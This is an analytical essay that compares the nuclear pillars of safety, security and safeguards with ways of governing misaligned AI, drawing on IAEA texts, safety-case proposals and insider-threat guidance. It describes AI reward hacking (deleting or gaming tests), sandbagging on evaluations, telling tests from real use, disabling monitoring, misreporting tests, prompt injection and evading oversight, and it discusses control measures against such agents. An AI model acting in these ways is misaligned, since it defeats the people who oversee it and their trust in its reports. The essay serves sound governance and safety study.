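# Where misaligned AI fits in the nuclear scheme of safety, security and safeguards

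## What nuclear safety, security and safeguards each guard against

Nuclear governance is the body of treaties, national laws, technical standards and inspections that states use to control the dangers of nuclear energy. It has three main functions, or pillars. Nuclear safety deals with accidents, nuclear security with theft, sabotage and other crimes, and nuclear safeguards with governments that might turn civilian material into weapons. Each defines the threat differently and has its own methods and legal basis. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body in Vienna whose statute came into force in 1957, works on all three.

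People who propose an international agency for artificial intelligence often take the IAEA as their model. The comparison is difficult because some AI systems may pursue goals that their makers did not intend, which uranium cannot do. To decide where such systems would belong in the nuclear scheme, it helps to know what safety, security and safeguards each cover.

### Accidents, crimes and governments

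The *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines safety as achieving proper operating conditions, preventing accidents and mitigating their consequences, so that workers, the public and the environment are protected from undue radiation risks. The standard example is an accidental loss of cooling. A reactor keeps producing heat after it is shut down because radioactive products in the fuel keep decaying, and the pumps that carry this heat away need electricity. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, a tsunami disabled the backup systems that should have stabilised the reactors after an earthquake, and fuel melted. A safety engineer asks whether the cooling would survive a loss of power, and the question is much the same whether the cause is a wave, a worn part or a tired operator. The glossary's explanatory note describes safety as concerning harm from radiation "whatever the cause",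 and the *Fundamental Safety Principles* (IAEA, 2006) apply the safety objective to "all circumstances that give rise to radiation risks".

Nuclear security guards against deliberate acts by people. The IAEA defines it as preventing, detecting and responding to "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts" that involve nuclear or other radioactive material, or the places and activities connected with it. Suppose a technician at a fuel plant, with a valid pass, smuggles out a little highly enriched uranium every month and alters the records to hide the loss. No equipment has failed, and the plant may be running perfectly. Security specialists call this technician an insider, someone with authorised access who could use it to do harm or to help others do it. Assessing such a threat means asking who might want the material, what they are able to do, and whether searches, locks and guards would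 stop them. States grade the protection according to what a thief would gain. The highest category includes two kilograms of fresh plutonium, or five of uranium enriched to 20% or more.

The third pillar, safeguards, guards against the government itself. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines safeguards as the technical means by which the agency verifies what states have undertaken in their agreements with it. A government might separate plutonium from the used fuel of a civilian reactor and send it to a weapons laboratory, which the IAEA calls diversion. Security guards would not stop the shipment, because they work for the same government. The IAEA also watches for misuse of declared plants. For example, a state could put undeclared uranium into an inspected reactor, let the neutrons turn some of it into plutonium, and remove it before inspectors counted the material. For most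 states under safeguards, diversion includes removing material from peaceful activities "for purposes unknown", so inspectors who find plutonium missing do not have to prove that anyone is building a bomb.

The pillars overlap more than the examples suggest. The IAEA states that no exact distinction exists between safety and security, and it gives sabotage of a nuclear facility as an event that can turn into a radiological emergency. Such sabotage would be both a security failure and a safety problem. *Interfaces among Safety, Security, and Safeguards (3S)* (Sanders, Pope and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Argonne National Laboratory and the US Department of Energy, distinguishes security from safeguards by who the wrongdoer is. Security deals with misuse by non-state actors, and safeguards deal with the activities of states. The paper also shows that the pillars can conflict. Safety and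 security both restrict physical access to nuclear material, while safeguards inspectors need to reach it, and the paper identifies unannounced inspections as a potential conflict with both safety and security.

Safety, security and safeguards differ in what causes the harm, not in the material or building involved. That cause determines who is suspected, what kind of proof is needed and, less obviously, how strong the law is.

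| Pillar | What starts the harm? | Who is under suspicion? | What must someone show? | How binding are international powers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Equipment failure, human error or a natural event | Nobody's motives; the doubt concerns the design and the operator's competence | The operator shows, before start-up and throughout the plant's life, that the installation meets its safety requirements | Treaty duties bind states, but other states can only review and question |
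| Security | A criminal or intentional unauthorised act | Outsiders and staff | The operator and the state show that their measures can prevent, detect and answer the threats that the state has identified | Some treaties and Security Council resolutions bind; the IAEA's detailed standards are guidance, and each state protects its own sites |
| Safeguards | A government's decision to divert material or misuse a plant | The state | The state accounts for its material, and the IAEA checks that the account is correct and complete | Agreements bind the state to accept inspection, with exceptions for the nuclear-weapon states |

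### How far the law reaches

In the last column, "binding" can mean that a state has a duty or that somebody else can check whether it performs the duty. Nuclear safety rules place many duties on states but provide for little outside checking. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) obliges each party to set up a regulator, license its nuclear power plants and forbid anyone to run one without a licence. Enforcement is entirely national, through a regulator that must be able to inspect a plant and suspend or revoke its licence. Prime responsibility for safety rests with the licence holder, and responsibility above that rests with the state where the plant stands.

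Internationally, the treaty relies on peer review. Each party reports on how it meets its obligations, the others send written questions, and delegates discuss the answers at a review meeting. The debates are confidential. If two parties disagree over the meaning of the treaty, they "shall consult". *The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*, an IAEA overview for the public, calls the treaty an "incentive" convention and the review "non-coercive". The IAEA, which counted 98 parties in December 2025, argues that the reviews improve safety because governments have to assess themselves and then answer for the assessment in front of their peers. That may well be right, but it depends on governments wanting to look competent. The timetable has also slipped. The treaty allows at most three years between review meetings, but the pandemic stopped the one planned for 2020 and the parties did not hold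 the next until 2023.

International rules on nuclear security are mostly voluntary, though some are legally binding. The IAEA's *Objective and Essential Elements of a State's Nuclear Security Regime*, the top document in its Nuclear Security Series, places responsibility for security "entirely with the State". The series consists of principles, recommendations and technical guidance that states may use to build or improve their own arrangements, and the IAEA's expert missions to review those arrangements are advisory. On its page about the legal framework, the IAEA describes the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and its 2005 Amendment as legally binding, and also lists a convention on nuclear terrorism and two UN Security Council resolutions. It acknowledges that no single instrument covers nuclear security comprehensively and that a number of states have either not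 joined the relevant instruments or not implemented them effectively. None of this law gives foreign inspectors the right to check the security of a plutonium store.

Safeguards give foreign inspectors the right to enter a state's facilities and measure its plutonium. The model for most agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972). Under it, a state agrees to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and the IAEA gains a "right and obligation" to ensure that they are applied. Inspectors may examine records, make their own measurements and use cameras and seals. For stores of plutonium, notice of a routine inspection can be as short as 24 hours, and the IAEA may carry out some routine inspections without notice. If the Board of Governors, the IAEA's executive body of member states, decides that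 an action by the state is essential and urgent, it can call on the state to act without delay, even during a dispute. Most disputes can go to a tribunal of three arbitrators, whose decisions bind both sides.

A state cannot ask the tribunal to review a finding by the Board that the IAEA is "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place. The Board may report the state to the United Nations on the basis of that finding, but must first give the government every reasonable chance to reassure it. Because the finding requires only a lack of assurance, a government that keeps disorderly records can be reported even if nobody has caught it making a weapon.

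Even in safeguards, the IAEA's powers are limited. The state must consent to each inspector the IAEA proposes. Routine inspections cover only agreed points in a plant, and inspectors must consult the government to get wider access. In the 1990s, undeclared material and activities were discovered in some states under full safeguards, which showed how much inspectors could miss by concentrating on declared sites. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model protocol under which states agree to provide more information and access. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges only states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. The five states it recognises as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) make voluntary offers, in which the government lists facilities and the IAEA chooses among them. Safeguards aim to detect diversion, within set quantities and deadlines,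 early enough that the prospect of discovery deters governments, but inspectors do not stop diversion themselves.

With those qualifications, international law is strongest in safeguards, the one pillar where the government itself is the suspect. A plausible reason is that in safety and security, other countries can rely on a government to license operators and catch thieves, but a government that might be taking plutonium cannot be the one to certify that none is missing. The choice of pillar for a new hazard would therefore affect how it is overseen. If states copied the nuclear arrangements as they stand, the hazard would be subject to peer review under safety and to inspections under safeguards.

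### How the three came to be "3S"

The three pillars developed separately, without a common design. The IAEA made its first safeguards inspection in 1962. It published its first guidance on physical protection in 1975, but security gained comparable standing only after 2001. The safety convention came in 1994, after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chornobyl.

The G8, a group of eight large industrial countries, took up the common name at its summit in Toyako, Japan, on 8 July 2008. Climate change and worries about energy supply had led a growing number of countries to consider nuclear power, many of them for the first time. Japan proposed a programme to help them prepare, which became the G8's *International Initiative on 3S-Based Nuclear Energy Infrastructure* (2008). "3S" stood for safeguards, safety and security, and the leaders took the abbreviation from an IAEA guide to the milestones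 a country passes on the way to its first reactor. The programme was modest and voluntary. Governments would exchange information and good practice, look for gaps in infrastructure and run joint projects, while each country remained responsible for its own safeguards, safety and security. Seven years later, Sanders and colleagues wrote that a single 3S culture had yet to emerge.

"3S" began as a reminder to newcomers not to neglect any of the three existing bodies of expertise they needed. It was never a theory of all the ways a dangerous technology can do harm, so a hazard that fitted none of the three would not refute it. The people who devised the scheme would have had no reason to consider that hazard.

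### What it means to call the material inert

They had no reason to think about it because the dangerous material in every hazard they dealt with was inert, though not in the physical sense. Plutonium gives off heat and decays into other elements, and too much of it in one place goes critical, meaning it starts a self-sustaining chain reaction. Used fuel can melt if nobody cools it.

The assumption is that nuclear material does not pursue aims or adapt to its guards. The material can still react physically to what operators do. Pushing in the control rods, for example, makes the chain reaction in a reactor core die down. But the core reacts the same way whether or not an inspector is present, and whether the operators are running a test or supplying a city. Likewise, plutonium in a store does not look for another way out when the plant manager adds a second lock.

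Under the IAEA's rules for grading nuclear material, states may lower the category of some used fuel by one level for as long as its radiation exceeds one gray per hour at one metre without shielding. A person standing there would take in a lethal dose within hours, which makes the fuel hard to steal. The same radiation would injure a guard as readily as a thief, and a physicist can calculate years in advance when it will become too weak to protect the fuel.

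All three pillars assume that nuclear material and equipment have no intentions of their own. Safety regulators let a plant start up on the strength of analysis and tests because a pump or fuel rod that passes a test today will behave the same way tomorrow under the same conditions. Safeguards inspectors weigh and measure material, and they can trace a gap in the accounts to an error, a loss or a person without suspecting the material of deceiving them. Security planners and safeguards inspectors do face opponents who watch the defences and look for a way round them, but those opponents are always human. The definition of security reflects this assumption by covering acts "involving or directed at" nuclear material, which treats the material as something people act upon.

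### A system with a goal nobody intended

A misaligned AI system has goals, and therefore actions, that differ from what its developers or deployers (the organisations that put it to use) intended. A "goal" here is a result the system steers towards, trying another route if one is blocked. The term does not imply consciousness or feeling.

Suppose a company trains an AI system to write software and rewards it whenever its programs pass a set of automatic tests. The company wants programs that work, but training may produce a system that aims to pass the tests, and most of the time the two aims lead to the same behaviour. Then the system meets a bug it cannot fix, and it deletes the test that would expose the bug. No part has broken, no intruder has got in, and no employee asked for this. The company responds by locking the test files. The lock would stop an ordinary software fault, but a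 system that aims to pass the tests may write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, with the bug still in place. The damage in this example is trivial, but both parts of the assumption about inert material have failed, because the system has an aim and its behaviour depends on what its guards have done.

Many harms from AI are more familiar. When a medical model recommends the wrong dose because of an error in its data, the failure resembles an accident. When a criminal gets a chatbot to write malicious code, the aim is the criminal's. A government that secretly trained a system in breach of a treaty would pose a problem familiar to safeguards inspectors. (AI companies also use the word "safeguards" for the filters on their models, which have nothing to do with inspecting states.) These cases have a fairly obvious place in the nuclear scheme. The system that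 deletes the test is harder to place because the unwelcome aim belongs to no person or government.

The definitions of safety, security and safeguards do not settle whether misaligned AI falls under one of the three pillars, several or none. Safety covers harm "whatever the cause", which could include an unintended goal. The security definition mentions intentional unauthorised acts without specifying who commits them. The IAEA narrows it to "intentional actions by people" only in the explanatory note, and elsewhere in the same glossary it applies the need-to-know rule to "individuals, processes, and systems". Safeguards bind governments rather than AI systems, but they are also the pillar in which inspectors independently check what the inspected party tells them, and that practice might suit a system capable of misleading the people who test it.

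## The view that misaligned AI is a safety problem

The simplest answer is to classify misaligned AI as a safety problem. On this view, the unintended goal is a design defect, like a valve that sticks in cold weather. When a coding system deletes the test that would expose its bug, no thief or saboteur is involved, and no government is hiding anything. The designers are the people who can fix the defect, and they should do so before anyone relies on the system.

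The defect often has a cause that engineers can find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes two common causes. One is a goal that only approximates what the developer wanted. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but the answers were not correct more often. The other is learning the wrong lesson from the training data. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Both errors arose in the developer's own work, in the feedback or in the range of situations used for training, so security against intruders would not have prevented them.

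A developer is still responsible for the harm its misaligned AI causes, even if that harm is called an accident. A nuclear regulator can suspend an operator's licence without showing that anyone meant harm. A similar rule for AI would let a regulator act on a dangerous system without first settling whether it has motives in any meaningful sense.

### Accidents, misuse and malfunctions

Researchers sorted AI risks this way well before the current systems existed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, called the division into misuse and accidents "prevailing" in the field. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly with malice. Accidents meant harm from AI systems "behaving in unintended ways", such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. That definition of accidents includes misaligned AI, because it covers any harmful behavior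 that people didn't intend, whatever the cause.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse left out "structure", the incentives and competition that surround a technology. They cited a fatal crash in early 2018 involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when the new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Even when misalignment is treated as a design defect, the decisive defect may lie outside the model.

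The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has three similar headings: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include ordinary reliability failures and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Systemic risks match the 2019 article's "structure" category only loosely, since they cover effects on jobs and on human autonomy. Whether or not the report was modelled directly on the article, both schemes group unintended harm with accidents.

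This shows how experts usually classify the problem, but the classification does not prove that safety methods can deal with it. Bengio and colleagues describe scenarios in which an AI system, unlike a faulty pump, would use advanced capabilities to undermine oversight. They also point out that a person could design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control. "Malfunction" would be a poor description of that case.

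### Accidents in which nothing breaks

"Malfunction" also seems an odd word for a system that does exactly what its training rewarded. Safety engineers had met the same puzzle in ordinary software. Nancy Leveson's 2004 paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* describes a chemical reactor in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. As instructed, the programmers had made the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant. One day the computer happened to receive a signal that a gearbox was low on oil just after it had added the catalyst, when it had only begun to increase the cooling water. It sounded the alarm and froze the controls, so the water stayed at a low rate, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the atmosphere.

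Every component, including the software, had worked as specified, so more reliable components would not have helped. Leveson concluded that safety is a property of a whole system, so nobody can tell whether a valve is safe without knowing the plant around it. In her account, a system is safe while controls enforce the necessary constraints on its behaviour, such as the requirement that the reactor have enough cooling water whenever it contains catalyst. These controls include managers, regulators and design procedures as well as machinery. Accidents happen when the controls are inadequate, whether because a part fails or because working parts interact badly. Leveson explained the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in the same way. Its software mistook sensor noise for a sign that the spacecraft had reached the surface, and so did not control its descent properly.

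This broader idea of an accident lets safety cover a system that works as built and still does harm. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) argue in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that AI may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. The coding system that deletes a test has met the condition for its reward, but there was no control to ensure that programs which pass the tests also work.

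Leveson's approach includes a method for finding such gaps in advance. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, then map who controls what, and what information they get back. For each control action, analysts ask whether harm could result if it were omitted, done wrongly, done at the wrong time or continued for the wrong duration.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied this method and two related ones to a generic AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. They identified a danger that an order to stop the agent could arrive too late. This can happen without anyone being careless, because the warning may sit in a queue or the company may take longer to approve the order than the agent takes to do the damage. They also found that published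 company policies gave someone the authority to expand an agent's deployment but gave nobody the authority to cut it back. As the agent's code accumulates, tests and reviewers may come to accept the patterns in its code as normal, including any systematic errors.

Carlucci and colleagues based their hypothetical company on public documents, so these are possible weaknesses for real companies to check, and nobody has confirmed that they occur. They still show what safety analysis can contribute even if it never examines the model's goals. A company that can stop and reverse an agent's work in time is better protected whether the agent is misaligned or merely clumsy.

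### What a developer would have to show

Under a proposal called "affirmative safety", an AI developer, like a nuclear operator, would have to show in advance that its activities keep risks acceptably low. A lack of evidence of danger would not be enough. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed prohibiting development above a threshold of computing power unless the developer could provide evidence that the risks were acceptably low. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) then described what that evidence might look like.

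Under the 2024 proposal, a regulator would start by listing hazards, then set a limit for each risk. The illustrative list has eight entries, including AI-enabled biological weapons, an economic shock and "widespread loss of control", for which the suggested limit is 1 in 100,000. Wasil and colleagues took their precedent from nuclear regulation, under which US reactor designs must show an expected frequency of core damage below 1 in 10,000 years.

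The nuclear figure is a rate over time, while the proposed AI limit has no time period and would need one. If twenty companies each ran a risk of 1 in 100,000 every year, the combined risk over a decade would be about 1 in 500. More basically, nobody knows how to calculate the number. Carlucci and colleagues give three reasons: researchers have no established way to break loss of control into measurable steps, there have been no catastrophic cases to count, and tests of a model's tendencies are still immature. Developers could still use a limit to judge how strong their evidence has to be, but a company that announced it had reached 1 in 200,000 would be guessing.

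The developer would also need several layers of protection, which nuclear engineers call defence in depth. For an AI coding agent, these might include restricted network access, automatic monitoring and human review of its code. The number of layers can overstate the protection, because a single cause may defeat several of them. Extra equipment can also create new dangers. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) described a 1966 accident at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium installed as an additional safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. They ranked redundancy and added protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a design safe, and preferred to remove the hazard or make it much less likely. For the coding agent, that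 would mean removing its ability to alter the tests before adding a second program to monitor it.

The developer would bring all this together in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose a company wants its coding system to work on the company's own software for a year. The main claim might be that the system will make no harmful change that staff cannot detect and reverse in time. Bengio and colleagues consider three conditions necessary for loss of control, so the company could support this claim by arguing that the system is not capable of evading oversight, has no tendency to try, or will not have the access it would need. Each argument needs its own evidence, and a reviewer looks for weaknesses in it. If the company upgrades the model, an argument based on the old model's lack of ability may no longer hold, and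 the company has to make the case again.

Wasil and colleagues proposed several kinds of technical evidence, some of which would come from the system's behaviour. In a sandwiching experiment, a novice helps to train an AI system by giving it feedback, and an expert then checks whether it has learned the task or only learned to produce answers that a novice would believe. This check would reveal the problem in the experiment where feedback made AI systems more convincing but no more correct.

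Other evidence would come from inside the model. Testers could prepare, say, 100 models that answer a set of questions identically. Some would always follow instructions, while an undisclosed number would ignore them whenever they inferred that the evaluator was not paying attention. The developer would have to identify the deceptive models from their internal workings alone. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no research on models' inner mechanisms that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case. They also hoped for mathematical proofs that a system would stay within safe limits, but thought much of that work lay in the future.

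Regulators would also review the company itself. It would have to protect its models from theft and have an emergency plan, perhaps with a way for the government to halt a dangerous experiment. Regulators could assess its safety culture, as international teams do at nuclear plants by watching the work, interviewing staff and examining past decisions.

Someone outside the company would then have to judge the case and be able to reject it. Wasil and colleagues contrasted this with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, which is voluntary and does not specify how much risk is acceptable. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) illustrates why independent review is useful even when a developer argues in good faith. It applied Leveson's method to a scenario for which other researchers had already sketched a safety case and identified further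 factors that would strengthen the argument.

*Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (Cha, 2024) looks to the IAEA's regulation of nuclear safety for an international model, although most people who invoke the agency are thinking of its inspectors. The proposal is mainly about what a national regulator should demand. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, Cha acknowledged that the comparison is limited because software is harder to monitor and control than nuclear material, and because private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early on.

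Those differences probably do less harm to a safety regime than to one based on inspections for hidden material. A regulator that licenses known companies can require them to submit their evidence without tracing every copy of a program, although it would still have to find companies that never applied. The weakness of a safety regime copied faithfully from the IAEA's is that nuclear safety relies internationally on peer review, so the power to stop a dangerous AI system would remain with national governments. Cha's model would therefore still need national regulators of the kind that Wasil and colleagues propose.

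Affirmative safety has spread since 2024, but mostly as a proposal. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adopted the idea and argued that developers must be responsible for demonstrating safety cases. Hatz found a new and fairly optimistic body of work on domestic safety regulation. Companies have moved in the same direction, with twelve publishing or updating safety frameworks in 2025 and OpenAI introducing safety cases in 2026. Legal standards are weaker. California requires frontier developers to publish frameworks that assess catastrophic risk, and the European Union's code of practice calls on them to evaluate and mitigate systemic risks. Carlucci and colleagues say that neither defines loss of control precisely enough to guide consistent oversight. A company can publish a framework without meeting the central demand of affirmative safety, which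 was to prove that its risk is below a limit set by somebody else.

### When the hazard reacts to the analysis

The main objection to the safety view is that safety analysis assumes a hazard behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, as a pump does. Some AI systems already give reason to doubt that assumption. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. They also report that models have become better at telling tests from real use. A safety case that relies on test results could therefore be least reliable for the systems that most need one.

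Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in one of their three methods, which examines how small variations in everyday work can add up to an accident. The method assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions, and it excludes "deliberate optimisation against the controls". An agent that changed its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate that assumption.

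Safety engineers can reply that they have always dealt with people as well as equipment. Leveson cited studies showing that operators modify their instructions even in nuclear power plants, often for sensible reasons, because they could not otherwise finish the work in time. Organisations adapt too. Before the 1984 disaster at the Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, cost cutting and political pressure had led managers to eliminate refrigeration, put off maintenance and reduce the workforce. These decisions together, rather than any one of them, made the plant so dangerous that almost any slight error could have caused a major accident. Leveson, following the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, argued that such adaptation is "not a random process". People under pressure search for ways to meet their targets, so an engineer who understands the pressure can predict where they will cut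 corners and design for it.

This is a good reply for much of what misaligned systems do. The coding system that deletes a test resembles a hurried operator who skips a check, and we can remedy both by changing what gets rewarded or making the shortcut impossible. The reply also answers the objection that safety engineering has no place for goals, since Leveson wanted accident models to include the goals and motives behind human behaviour.

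The reply is less convincing when nobody knows what the system is trying to achieve. Engineers can predict an operator's shortcuts because they know roughly what operators want, which is to finish the shift, meet the target and go home unhurt. The developers of a misaligned system may not know its goal. Most operators also don't study the inspector's methods in order to defeat them, as a misaligned system might. Barrett and colleagues state that their framework does not try to address alignment, and they leave open whether it could apply to AI systems that match or exceed human intelligence.

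A defender of the safety view can accept all this and still classify misaligned AI as a safety problem. The IAEA's definition of safety allows engineers to test a system as though it were trying to deceive them, and the test with 100 models takes this approach. But a safety regulator who worked this way would have to ask what goals the system has, what it has access to and how it might get around the controls on it, which are the questions security specialists ask about an insider.

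## The view that misaligned AI is a security problem: the AI as insider

People who treat misaligned AI as a security problem start from an AI agent's position in an organisation. A company that lets an agent read its files, use its passwords and change its software gives it much the same opportunities as a trusted employee has. The company knows that a few employees steal or sabotage but cannot tell in advance which ones will, so it limits what anyone can do alone, watches for irregularities and prepares for a betrayal. On the security view, it should treat the agent the same way, whether or not anyone can explain how an unintended goal arose.

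The nuclear industry has detailed guidance on employees who turn against their employer. The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) defines an "adversary" as any individual who performs or attempts a malicious act. It defines an insider as any individual with authorised access, even if only to sensitive information, who "could commit, or facilitate the commission of" a criminal or intentional unauthorised act. Because of the word "could", every welder, guard and visiting inspector with a pass is an insider, though hardly any are adversaries. Operators take precautions against all of them because the dangerous few are hard to tell from the rest.

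This breadth would be useful for AI because a company could put an agent under insider controls based on what it can access, without first proving that it is misaligned. The IAEA's definition refers to individuals, so it does not currently cover AI agents, but the European Union's code of practice already counts AI models among a developer's possible insiders.

### Access, authority and knowledge

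According to the IAEA, insiders have at least one of three advantages over an outsider: access, authority and knowledge. One of these can be enough. For example, a manager at headquarters who seldom enters the plant could still use their authority to issue a false delivery order for nuclear material.

An AI agent that maintains a company's software may have all three. It has access to the code, and the IAEA counts remote access through a computer network as well as physical entry. It has authority if it can approve changes or give instructions to other agents. It may know where the tests are, what the monitoring system records, and which kinds of changes reviewers tend to approve with little scrutiny.

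Insiders can also take their time. The IAEA warns of "protracted theft", in which someone repeatedly removes amounts too small for the instruments to detect. Bunn (2017), in *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials*, gives the example of Leonid Smirnov, a trusted employee of a Russian nuclear plant who stole 1.5 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium in 1992, a little at a time over several months. A coding agent could do something similar by weakening a program's security slightly in each of fifty updates, none of which would look strange by itself. Nuclear operators guard against slow theft partly by periodically inventorying all their material. A software company could likewise compare the whole program with an earlier version, as well as reviewing each update.

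The IAEA also sorts insiders by whether they are aware of what they are doing and by what they are willing to do, and each category has a plausible AI counterpart.

| Category | A human example | A comparable AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unwitting | An employee clicks on a malicious link and lets an intruder into the network | An agent follows instructions that an outsider has hidden in a document |
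| Passive | An employee tells thieves where the material is and does nothing else | An agent gives confidential information to an outsider who is planning an attack |
| Active, non-violent | A worker disables an alarm, opens a door or falsifies records | An agent switches off its own monitoring or reports tests that it never ran |
| Active, violent | A guard uses force against colleagues | An agent in control of a robot injures someone who tries to stop it |

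An unwitting agent is a familiar security problem because the harmful aim belongs to an outsider. A misaligned agent pursuing its own aim would usually be an active, non-violent insider, since most AI systems have little ability to use physical force.

However, the IAEA also predicts how insiders in each category will behave, and these predictions are harder to apply to AI. It expects a passive insider to withdraw if they are likely to be identified. It thinks an active, non-violent insider might risk detection but probably not identification, and will stop if challenged. Operators can therefore send ordinary operations staff to deal with some irregularities, whereas a violent insider calls for the same response as an armed intruder. These expectations are reasonable for people, who could lose their jobs or go to prison. An AI agent faces neither penalty, so a company should not assume that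 it will stop when challenged.

### Motives and opportunities

The IAEA divides its countermeasures into preventive and protective measures, though some are both. Preventive measures reduce the number of potential adversaries and their opportunities to do harm. Protective measures detect, delay and respond to a malicious act once it has begun, and limit the damage.

Much of the preventive work concerns motives, which the IAEA lists as money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion, alone or in combination. Before hiring, an employer checks an applicant's identity, qualifications and work history, and looks for debts, drug dependence or grievances. During employment, it repeats some of these checks, offers help to people in difficulty and tries to provide good working conditions, because these improve morale and loyalty.

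De Laet's *Aftercare Guidelines* (2024), written for Belgian nuclear operators and transport companies, calls screening "only a snapshot" and recommends continued attention to changes in behaviour. The warning signs include job dissatisfaction, social isolation, financial problems and a reluctance to follow rules. Only the last has an obvious equivalent in an AI agent, which has no debts and can't be made loyal with a pay rise.

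Dresselaers (2018), a Belgian security official, made the underlying assumption explicit in *Dealing with Insider Threat in the Nuclear Industry*, telling a workshop that "the threat is a human being". Dresselaers defined threat as intent (desire and expectation) multiplied by capability (knowledge and resources). By this rule of thumb, there is no threat if either factor is zero, so an employer can work on reducing both. A company may have no reliable way to measure an AI agent's intent, so it would be wiser to concentrate on limiting the agent's capability.

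The IAEA's measures for reducing opportunity apply to AI almost unchanged. The agency advises operators to divide up areas, duties, working hours and information so that no insider has enough access, authority or knowledge to complete a malicious act alone. On computer systems, each user should have only the privileges that the work requires. A company could give a coding agent access that expires after each task and no power to approve its own changes. It could also keep a record of actions that the agent cannot alter, set up false targets, as the IAEA suggests, and watch for attempts to open files that no legitimate task requires.

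Delay is less useful against an AI agent. In a plutonium store, locks and barriers slow a thief while guards are on their way. The IAEA acknowledges that delay may not work against someone who already has the credentials for a computer system, and that such a person might compromise several physically separate assets at once. For computers, it therefore recommends relying on prevention and, even more, on detection and response. An AI agent does nearly all its work on computers and may act faster than staff can react. A company can restore some delay by holding every important change for an hour before it takes effect, but it would lose some of the speed it bought the agent for.

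### The sabotage of Doel-4

Nuclear operators have had to protect plants against insiders they could not identify. On 5 August 2014, someone at the Doel-4 reactor in Belgium opened a valve by hand and drained the lubricating oil from the steam turbine, which seized up. The culprit also turned round the sign on the valve so that it still read "closed", according to the Belgian public broadcaster BRF, which put the cost of the repairs and the shutdown at almost €140 million. Security had failed, but the turbine stood in the non-nuclear part of the plant. World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014) reported that the plant shut down automatically and that the regulator found no effect on the safety of workers or the public.

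Prosecutors concluded that the saboteur must have been an employee or subcontractor with access to the technical zone, as Galindo reported in *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor*. They could not identify the person because the operator had not properly matched access cards to individual jobs and the area had too few cameras, which left too many suspects. The authorities closed the file in 2022. The motive is also unknown, but Bunn suggests that the sabotage may have been a message to management, because draining the turbine oil could not have caused a release of radioactivity.

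The investigation also exposed the limits of background checks. Ilyass Boughalab, a contractor's employee who inspected welds, had received clearance for the plant's most sensitive areas. He left to fight for the Islamic State almost two years before the sabotage and had nothing to do with it. His family said he became radicalised after receiving his clearance. If so, the original check could not have revealed it.

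The Belgian regulator tightened security without waiting to learn who had opened the valve or why. The Brussels Times, in *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations*, reported that the new requirements included extra cameras, changes to access badges and a "four eyes" rule, under which employees may enter certain areas only in pairs. These measures might not have stopped the saboteur, but they would probably have shortened the list of suspects. They also work in much the same way against a terrorist, an angry employee or a blackmailed technician.

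An AI company could likewise discover harmful code and be unable to tell whether a hacker, an employee or a misaligned agent was responsible. Like a safety regulator, it could still act before anyone had determined the agent's goals, by removing the access that allowed the code to be added and requiring a second reviewer.

### Replacing "person" with "entity"

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, make the most developed case for treating AI systems as insiders. Martin is a former head of the British government's centre for protecting national infrastructure, and Mercer studies AI agents at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who breaks an organisation's trust through conduct that could do harm, and argue that the definition also works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". An organisation extends trust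 by giving access to things it values, and it can give that access to software as well as staff.

They classify insiders by five main variables, which they think make sense for both people and AI systems:

- **Intentionality** is how far the insider acts deliberately. In an AI system, a harmful aim might come from its design or instructions, or emerge without anyone having planned it.
- **External influence** is how far someone outside directs the insider. A foreign intelligence service might recruit an employee or manipulate a model.
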